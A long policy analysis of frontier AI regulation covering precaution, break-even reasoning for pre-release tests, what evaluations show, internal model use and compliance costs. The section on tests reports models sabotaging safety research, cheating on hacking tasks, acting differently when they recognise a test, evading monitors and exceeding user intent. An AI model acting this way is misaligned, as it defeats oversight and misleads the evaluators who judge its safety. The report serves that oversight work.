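Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026. In January they will control the committees that decide which bills move forward. Sanders expects to chair one of those committees, though not one with primary responsibility for AI. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus, and a group of business leaders has called for the government to have the power to halt catastrophically risky models. On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published the outline of another AI safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

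The Democrats still cannot pass a law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate. If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every Democrat voted in favor. Democrats also disagree among themselves about what a final bill should include. A narrow emergency power has better prospects than a ban because it has Republican sponsors in the House and at least one frontier developer accepts the principle.

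Public opinion favors more control, but the polls do not show how much power people would give an official. In September 2025, City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reported a YouGov poll in which 90% of Britons backed "pre-approval before training frontier models" and 95% wanted a power to shut down unsafe AI. Fewer, nearly four in five, supported creating a British AI regulator, even though somebody would have to give the approval. The wording probably affected the answers, but the newspaper did not print the questions. In the United States, 64% of adults told AP-NORC in September 2026 that AI was developing "too fast", but someone can believe that without wanting the president's appointees to decide which models go on sale.

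## Who bears the burden of proof

Supporters and opponents of a power to block models disagree partly because nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. If officials could show that a model had a one-in-five chance of enabling a devastating attack, few governments would let it go on sale. Usually the evidence is less clear, and the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. A developer that bears it must show that the model is safe enough before selling it, whereas if the government bears it, the model goes on sale unless officials show that it is too dangerous.

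Many rules split the burden of proof between developers and governments. The EU makes developers assess their own models, but the Commission must justify asking for measures against a systemic risk. The US commerce secretary would likewise have to justify an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. China's launch tests put more of the burden on companies.

### Weak and strong precaution

People who want developers to bear the burden of proof often appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law and has many versions. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, a weak version, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This version does not require developers to prove anything, and a government can accept it and still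 reject a measure because it costs too much.

The European Commission adopted a moderate version of the precautionary principle in 2000. Under this version, officials should start with a scientific evaluation of the possible harm, compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and keep their measures proportionate. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein considered this approach generally sensible in his influential critique of the principle, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003).

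Strong versions of the precautionary principle reverse the burden of proof. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, places it on whoever proposes a risky activity. As Sunstein notes, the effect of this rule depends on what the proposer has to show. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, told the US Senate that activities with a risk of significant damage should not go ahead until science shows that the damage will not occur. No frontier developer could meet that standard, because even tests that find no dangerous abilities cannot prove that a model has none.

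A safety case is a more achievable form of proof, in which the developer presents a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and carmakers and health care providers have since adopted it.

Versions of the principle also differ in what they require governments to do. Sunstein cites a list by the legal scholar Richard Stewart, in which the weakest version only permits regulation under uncertainty, stronger ones require safety margins or the best available technology, and the strongest requires prohibition. Sunstein adds a version that requires only disclosure, which is close to California's SB 53. The EU's AI Act resembles the technology version because it requires state-of-the-art evaluation unless the developer shows that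 its model poses no systemic risk. The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar is stricter than even Stewart's prohibition, which a developer could lift by showing that there was no appreciable risk.

Sunstein doubted that anyone could rank whole countries by how cautious they are. At the time, Europe was stricter about hormones in beef, and the United States was stricter about mad cow disease. AI policy is similarly uneven. China checks chatbots for political content before launch but doesn't check whether they help with biological weapons. The NSA's benchmark under Trump's June order covers only hacking.

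### The value of waiting

The case for precaution is strongest when nobody can undo the harm. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein argued that regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should accept some delay or expense now to keep the option of preventing it later. A company keeps that option when it offers a model as a hosted service but loses it when it publishes the model's parameters. Officials therefore have more reason to ask for a month of testing before an open-weight release than before a hosted one, if that month is likely to reveal something important.

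Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that can learn about a technology either by using more of it, which risks irreversible harm, or by letting time pass, which postpones the benefits. The company gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does.

The two economists prove that the best policy in the worst case is to cap how quickly the company can scale up, with officials adjusting the cap as they learn more. The company may know things that officials do not, but it is also more willing to gamble than society is. So if it scales up more slowly than the cap allows, its reasons for caution are good enough for society too. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to a few partners, and later to more security professionals, worked somewhat like such a cap, although Anthropic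 set it for itself.

Governments can also pause AI development too early. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote in June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, but that breach also did limited damage. Their judgment is reasonable about what people learned, but the good outcome does not settle whether continuing was a wise risk in 2023.

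The value of a longer pause depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative scenario in which a developer at full speed has a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control of its AI. Under one version of a policy that devotes the developer's computing power to safety research before it resumes its original pace, the risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the result holds only if safety research is productive enough. If a pause stopped safety research too, the danger from existing models would continue and nobody would learn how to reduce it.

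### The costs of precaution

Sunstein's main objection is that a strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". It forbids any step that might cause serious harm, but delay can cause serious harm too, so it also forbids delay. A strict drug regulator protects patients from unsafe medicines, but other patients suffer while they wait for a medicine that works. Similarly, a month's delay to a model like Mythos Preview, which found thousands of software flaws, could leave hospitals exposed to attackers for another month.

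He thinks the principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice some risks more than others. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. After the summer of 2026, officials could easily picture a model escaping from a test, but they would find it harder to picture the patients who would have benefited if a model had not come out a month late.

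Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument about the harm of delay much further. Stuart Russell compares building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom, a philosopher, compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. His analysis counts only people who already exist. Because they will die of age and disease unless something changes, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In the online discussion of the paper, he said that this was not the view he would endorse all things considered. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss and the case for speed is much weaker. Even in the narrower analysis, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which is when a pre-release test would take place.

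Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes "permissionless innovation" as the alternative to precaution: innovators should be free to experiment without prior approval, and targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he argues that policy built on hypothetical worst cases also prevents good outcomes, and cites nuclear power as an industry that precaution stifled. Reason, a libertarian magazine, adds that existing hazards keep harming people while new technology is delayed, and that AI could reduce some of those hazards through better medicines and diagnostics.

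Thierer allows an exception for harm that is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". This is too narrow for regulating frontier AI. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening is not highly probable, but if it would kill millions, most people would give something up to make it less likely.

His preference for dealing with harm afterwards also assumes that someone can then repair it. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an essay on the proposed sale of Anthropic's shares, argues that insurance, liability and compensation funds work only if money can repair the harm. Moreover, shareholders can lose only what they invested, so a company does not bear the full cost of a catastrophe.

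Some people who generally favor light regulation accept part of this reply. Dean Ball, who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, agrees with Thierer that light regulation helped American computing and the internet succeed. But in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that AI is different and that Mythos shows why a hands-off approach is unlikely to work. He also rejects licensing modeled on drug approval because he doubts one agency could deal with every risk from a general-purpose technology.

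### Saving precaution for catastrophes

Supporters of precaution can answer much of Sunstein's objection by applying strict rules only to extreme dangers. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed guarding against the worst case when three conditions hold: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about the gains they would give up. The danger must also be realistic. In his example, one choice leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and the other to winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should make the safer choice, because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of death.

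In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) supported special precautions against catastrophe, partly because politicians tend to put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. In *‘We simply do not know’*, a 2024 article that discusses AI, he objected that people usually care about what they would give up for such protection, and that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. He still concluded that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

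Permanently banning superintelligence would mean giving up all its possible benefits, while a 30-day test would delay one model's benefits by a month. Gardiner's principle therefore supports the test much more strongly than the ban.

### A break-even calculation

Officials can judge a modest precaution by comparing its cost with the harm it is likely to prevent. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a 30-day test costs society 1 unit in delay, the model has a 1% chance of a severe flaw, and the test finds and averts half of such flaws. The test then has a 0.5% chance of preventing a disaster, so it pays if the loss averted exceeds

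1 / (0.01 × 0.5) = 200 units.

If a month's delay costs $100 million, for example, the flaw would have to cause more than $20 billion in damage. That is 20 times the property damage at which California's law treats an incident as catastrophic.

The result is sensitive to the estimates, and false alarms raise it further. Suppose the test also wrongly flags 10% of safe models, and each false alarm costs another 5 units while the company investigates. Because 99% of models are safe, false alarms add 0.99 × 0.1 × 5, or about 0.5 units, to the expected cost of every test. There would also be about 20 false alarms for every real flaw averted.

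| Chance of a severe flaw | Share of flaws averted | False alarms | Loss above which the test pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | None | 200 units |
| 0.1% | 50% | None | 2,000 units |
| 10% | 50% | None | 20 units |
| 1% | 10% | None | 1,000 units |
| 1% | 90% | None | 111 units |
| 1% | 50% | 10% of safe models, 5 units each | 299 units |

The share of flaws averted should include only harm that would have happened without the test. A government test adds little if the developer would have found and fixed the same flaws anyway. It also adds less if the developer can ignore the result. If a company acts on only half of the flaws officials report, the test averts 25% of flaws instead of 50%, and the break-even loss doubles to 400 units. Giving officials the power to block launches can therefore make the same test more valuable, if they use it on the right models.

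The formula can help even when nobody knows the probability of a severe flaw. If such a flaw would cause a loss of 10,000 units, the test is worth running whenever that probability exceeds 1 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 0.02%. Officials who disagree about whether it is 0.1% or 5% can still agree to run the test. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis when officials can put some limits on what might happen, and warns that it fails when they cannot. Human extinction is the hardest case for the formula, because the loss is so large that almost any probability would justify almost any precaution. Bostrom's argument creates the same difficulty for delay.

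### From estimates to policies

People who accept the same formula can still reach opposite policies. Suppose two officials agree that a severe flaw would cause a loss of 1,000 units and a false alarm a loss of 5. The first thinks that 5% of models have such a flaw, and that the test averts half of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of safe models. The test is then worthwhile if a severe flaw would cause a loss of more than about 50 units, so the first official would make it mandatory. The second thinks that only 0.1% of models have such a flaw, and that the test averts 20% of the flaws and wrongly flags 20% of safe models. This raises the break-even loss to about 10,000 units, so the second official would conclude that the test is not worthwhile.

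Governments have not published estimates like these, so their positions can be compared only through what officials have said. Virkkunen warned that competition may lead companies to test too little, which implies that a legal duty to test would avert more harm. Trump's June order gives more weight to the cost of rules, though it treats hacking as dangerous enough to justify a voluntary test. British ministers emphasize that their institute already helps companies fix flaws, which would mean that a law adds less. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers think rapidly self-improving AI is still far off, which implies a low probability for now.

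In India, estimates of the risks changed along with policy. Krishnan had warned against early regulation, but nine months later, in October 2026, Vaishnaw called for a law because, he said, the risks had grown.

A shorter test causes less delay but may avert fewer flaws. The White House cut its planned access period from 90 days to 30, which reduced the maximum delay by two-thirds. If delay costs 1 unit a month and either test averts half of the flaws, the break-even loss falls from 600 units to 200. But if the shorter test averts only a third as many flaws as the longer one, the break-even loss stays at 600 despite the shorter delay.

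Governments can also fund better estimates before they choose a policy. In June 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to establish an AI security institute that will provide technical expertise and support strategic risk assessment, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026). Such an institute can help officials estimate how often models have severe flaws and how many of those flaws a test would catch, but it cannot tell them how much a society should give up to avoid a small chance of disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models AI's possible effects on growth and human survival, found that its results were extremely sensitive to how strongly people dislike risk. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* argues that elected leaders should decide how much risk to tolerate.

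## What pre-release tests can show

Developers and governments tested frontier models heavily in 2025 and 2026, and they were much better at finding dangers than at ruling them out.

### What evaluators measure

A capability test measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards switched off. UK AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of a company doing sensitive research. The model starts connected to the network but without a login, and must take control of the research division's Windows machines without hints. On December 1, 2026, the institute announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

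A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get dangerous help from the model that customers will use. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways around the model's refusals, especially universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. They often report how long a skilled team needed to find one.

Other researchers study whether a model makes an amateur more dangerous. They give some volunteers the model and others only the internet, ask everyone to do a harmless task that resembles a step in making a weapon, and compare the results. If 10% of volunteers succeed without the model and 20% with it, researchers need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would be hard to recruit and test 400 volunteers within the 30 days that Trump's June order allows.

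Evaluators also test whether a model tends to misbehave when it has the chance. In a test of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Anthropic's older Opus 4.6. The institute cautioned that it had tried only a few scenarios.

In an outside audit, someone independent checks a developer's records and controls. Audits like those under the White House Accord provide more evidence about the company than about the model.

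### Finding a danger and ruling one out

A model that breaks into a simulated network once has the ability to do so, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers gave it too little time or poor tools. UK AISI therefore said that its Zero Energy results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

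Successes also depend on the test conditions. The simulated network had no human defenders, some Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than the institute intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

Models can also cheat. UK AISI gave five of them hacking tasks with clear rules, and all five broke them in some runs, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking systems outside the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute treats these figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. An evaluator who doesn't notice the cheating will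 overestimate what the model can do.

A model that commits no harmful acts in testing can still commit many after release. Suppose evaluators give a model 1,000 tasks and see no harmful act. If the model commits one with probability p on each task, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. The evaluators can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. If customers then give the model 10 million tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 30,000 harmful acts a day. More testing lowers the limit, but only if the test tasks resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way in both.

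Reassuring test results are easy to overinterpret. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, that the GPT-5.6 models had been unable to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. UK AISI's Zero Energy results for GPT-5.6 Sol support that finding. But in July, Sol played a part in the Hugging Face breach. This is consistent with the test results, because a more capable research model carried out most of the breach and Hugging Face may have been easier to enter than OpenAI's test targets. Still, a regulator would have been wrong to conclude from the test that Sol would not take part in a real break-in. The same system card contained a more useful warning, that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks.

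### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell a test from real work may behave better in the test than it will for customers. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. The researchers showed each model 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked up to five yes-or-no questions about whether each record came from a test. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the company's older ones.

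That experiment asked models directly, so it does not show how often they suspect a test unprompted. A November study by OpenAI measured this in models' written reasoning. Depending on the model, suspicion of a test appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of examined sessions in which people used OpenAI's coding tool for real work, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Models may also recognize a test without writing it down. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites research by Anthropic that found internal signs of recognition in about 26% of problems in a standard programming test but under 1% of real conversations.

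It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it did not. Suspicion may not have caused this difference, because the episodes that made the model suspicious may have differed in other ways. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be the correct answer, but it went ahead with the dangerous task.

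Other results differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), OpenAI found that the models most focused on how they might be graded followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were.

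Regulators could correct for a model's recognition of tests if developers measured how that recognition changes its behavior. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports internal signs that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the card for giving little or no estimate of how Mythos 5.2 would have behaved without that awareness. Researchers have a partial remedy. They trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. Evaluators cannot do this if they can only send the model questions over the internet.

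In one case, an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the test. This was honest, but it means the release decision depends on how the law treats inconclusive evidence.

### Less reasoning to read

Evaluators learn a lot from the reasoning that models write before they act, but this reasoning is becoming a less dependable source. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2, 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at UK AISI reported that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

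One experiment measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only six-minute problems, ifeng reported. In simulations, recent models also got past monitors more often than older ones. The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehavior that requires long reasoning or is hard to hide, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

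Access to a model's full reasoning does not always make violations easier to detect. In a UK AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also read the reasoning, Exame reported. The cause is unknown, but the institute noted that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. The institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

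Companies rely on monitoring after launch to catch what their pre-release tests missed. If that monitoring catches less, governments will have to rely more on the tests.

### Dangers that come before release

Even a perfect test at release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, had been through outside testing, but OpenAI was running it with reduced safeguards, so fixes to the public version's safeguards could not have prevented the breach.

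Companies are also using unreleased models for more important work. UK AISI told the prime minister in a letter of November 30 that Claude models did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to Inc. Russia, UK AISI also warned in the letter that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them, so governments learn late what the models can do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that staff at both companies considered some internal models too dangerous to release. If they are right, a release rule could work as intended while the most dangerous models kept running inside the companies.

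Existing and proposed rules differ widely in whether they reach this stage:

| Rule or proposal | Does it reach internal use? | How |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly, though companies could contest it | Developers must manage risks from development, but the Act excludes research before a model goes on the market |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Yes, through disclosure | Large developers send the state summaries of internal-use risks, normally every quarter |
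| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Companies must assess and reduce risks during development, with no sanctions for at least a year |
| China's 2023 measures | No | They exempt models that a company does not offer to the public |
| US June order | No | The government may see a model shortly before trusted partners do |
| White House Accord | Yes, voluntarily | Companies monitor their own models during training |
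| Australia's plan | Yes, in outline | Companies would maintain security controls throughout development |
| Japan's planned bill | No | It would cover services with enough users in Japan |
| American AI Security Act | No | The NSA would test models before deployment |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | The commerce secretary could suspend development or internal use in an emergency |
| *Guardrails for Growth* | Yes | A British regulator could pause high-risk training and testing |

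None of the laws in force requires a developer to pass a test before using a model internally. A quarterly summary like California's could reach officials after a breach has happened.

Requiring approval for every internal version would be impractical because developers produce so many. A rule could instead apply at a few important moments, such as when a company first gives a model to most of its staff. Dario Amodei, for example, has proposed a wait before a company uses a powerful model to build its successor.

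Governments could also regulate the environments where companies run tests. Several of the summer's incidents, including those at Anthropic's outside testing company, were failures of containment as well as of the models. Inspectors can check a test environment without deciding how dangerous the model is. A standard might require changes like those UK AISI made after its August incident. The institute tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

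### Small teams and short windows

Good tests take much longer to build than to run. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it. Computing power was hardly the obstacle, since a typical run cost $168. The institute needed people who could build a realistic network, and it will need them again to build a test that can distinguish between stronger models.

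CAISI has less than a third of UK AISI's staff and far less money, even with a loan that raised its 2026 funding to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. Some of that difference may be because CAISI can do classified work, which a public document would leave out.

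New models arrive quickly enough to strain even a well-funded institute. Anthropic produced four versions of Mythos between April and November 2026. If the five developers that have agreements with CAISI each released a major model every ten weeks, and CAISI tested each one for 30 days, it would be testing about two models at any time. It would also need to recheck models already on sale, because better tools or more computing power can make an old model more capable.

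UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the August incident and could resume most of its work only around October 1. A 30-day window that fell within the pause would have ended without those tests. Under the American AI Security Act, a similar interruption at the NSA could allow a model to be released unchecked.

### Evaluators and the companies they examine

An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid offending it. UK AISI's temporary loss of access to new models in September may have resulted more from pressure from Washington than from the companies' own wishes. But *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that within the previous month Anthropic had already declined to submit a model for testing.

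A legal right of access like the European Commission's would help. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also called for independent evaluators to be able to examine developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

Expert evaluators with no ties to the companies are harder to find. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led alignment work on OpenAI's models. Governments that refused to hire people with such a background would lose many of the best candidates. They could instead require evaluators to disclose financial interests and to wait before returning to a company they had examined.

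Government evaluators need independence from politicians too. When the US government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, CAISI had apparently tested the model a few days earlier, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision. The outcome depended mostly on a struggle among officials and business leaders close to the president. Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. That would remove one conflict of interest, but it would not oblige anyone to act on CAISI's test results.

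### What imperfect tests still catch

Supporters of testing can answer that tests can make a model safer without proving it safe. Before the launch of GPT-5.6, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and acted to counter them, according to a summary of the system card by Penligent, a security company. The institute expected further testing to uncover similar attacks, so the fixes made misuse harder but didn't end it. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). Every system remained vulnerable.

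There is less published evidence that government tests change releases. In June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, after showing officials what the models could do. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government "picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The government published no test results to explain its request, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular finding led to it.

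Testing before release can help defenders even when nobody blocks the model. In December OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and both brought forward the replacement of their own encryption to the first half of 2027. No law required these tests, so the episode is better evidence for testing than for making it compulsory.

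Tests also leave a record of what a developer knew. Because OpenAI warned that GPT-5.6 tended to exceed its instructions, investigators can ask what the company did with that knowledge before July. A developer that expects such questions has a reason to act on a bad result, but only if someone outside the company sees the record. Outsiders are less likely to see it in the United States now that CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments.

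The reply is weaker if officials or customers treat a pass as proof of safety. In its November letter, UK AISI found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. To limit false reassurance, *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that ends in a restricted claim instead of a score. For example, an evaluator might certify that a model refused to help with hacking in tests it showed no sign of recognizing as tests. A regulator could then approve the model for similar uses and ask for new evidence before the company gave it access to a power grid.

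## The cost to competitiveness

Opponents of pre-release rules argue that the rules drive away investment and slow a country's AI industry. This could happen if companies spend heavily on compliance, launch products later, move abroad, or stay out of the market because they are too small to comply. Each of these effects needs separate evidence, because a required two-month wait could cost a company much more than a required report.

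Frontier rules are too new to have produced much evidence about their effect on competitiveness. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, California's law is less than a year old, and South Korea has promised not to fine anyone before 2027. Most studies are therefore about data protection law or general AI rules, which affect thousands of businesses.

### Compliance spending

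The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of compliance costs for frontier developers. The nonprofit, which wanted stricter duties, estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding text then under negotiation. It assumed that each model would need an outside evaluation, technical documentation, a quality management system, and five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries.

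| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The percentages are probably too low. They are calculated by counting the full price of the chips as part of the investment in each model, although a company can use the same chips for later models. If only a tenth of the hardware cost were counted for GPT-4, compliance would come to about 1.2% of the investment. The estimate also leaves out the cost of securing a model against theft, which the final Act requires.

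American estimates are rougher. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that frontier developers report to it every quarter, and expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. That is about 333 hours each. Three industry groups replied that the real burden would be much larger, and one executive, who runs a payments company and not an AI laboratory, put it at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*

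In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several chatbots how long a frontier company would need to comply with an early version of New York's RAISE Act. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and Rinehart, a critic of the bill, took the wide range as a sign of how uncertain the cost was. But even 2,810 hours at $300 an hour would cost about $843,000, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's requirements.

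Frontier developers spend far more on computing than compliance is estimated to cost. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. A compliance bill of $10 million, roughly ten times The Future Society's figure for GPT-4, would equal 2% of the spending on final runs and 0.2% of the total.

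Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion about a draft of the EU's Code of Practice. He wrote in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that big companies could mostly meet its heaviest requirements, though he had other criticisms of the draft.

The large cost figures in this debate usually come from general AI rules. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that the AI Act could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system. That estimate dates from 2021, before drafts of the Act contained any duties for frontier models. California's economists expected a typical business to spend $6,768 on its first risk assessment under new privacy rules. In their middle scenario, about 26,000 businesses would have to do one, which brought the total to $177 million. A frontier rule costs each company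 more but covers very few companies.

Frontier rules are also cheap to follow partly because they require what leading developers already do. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that most AI companies would not have to change much. If he was right, the law's main benefit would have been to stop those companies from weakening their safety practices later. A rule that required developers to do much more would cost more than these estimates.

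### Delayed launches

Delaying a release can cost a company much more than the paperwork does. If a new model would add $100 million a month to its developer's revenue, a one-month delay would cost about a hundred times The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs for GPT-4. Neither the EU nor California requires such a delay, but the American AI Security Act could impose one of up to 60 days. Some of that time would overlap with the months in which companies already use new models internally, so the real delay might be shorter.

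Companies have delayed or withheld many AI products in the EU, but mostly because of laws that have nothing to do with frontier safety.

| Product | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, two months after opening in 180 countries | Data protection law |
| Meta AI | Meta paused its European launch in June 2024 and went ahead in March 2025 | Data protection law |
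| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | Reached the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | Digital Markets Act |
| Apple's Siri AI on the iPhone and iPad | In June 2026 Apple said it had no date for the EU | Digital Markets Act |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI limited it to vetted partners in June 2026 | US government request |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI delayed it in September 2026 | OpenAI's own safety concerns |

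The delay of Siri AI shows how easily people can blame the wrong law. The Digital Markets Act is a competition law that requires large platforms to open their devices to rivals. Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* reported Apple's claim that the Act would force it to give other companies' assistants almost unlimited access to users' devices. Apple proposed an intermediary to control this access and an 18-month rollout, and said that the Commission had rejected every proposal.

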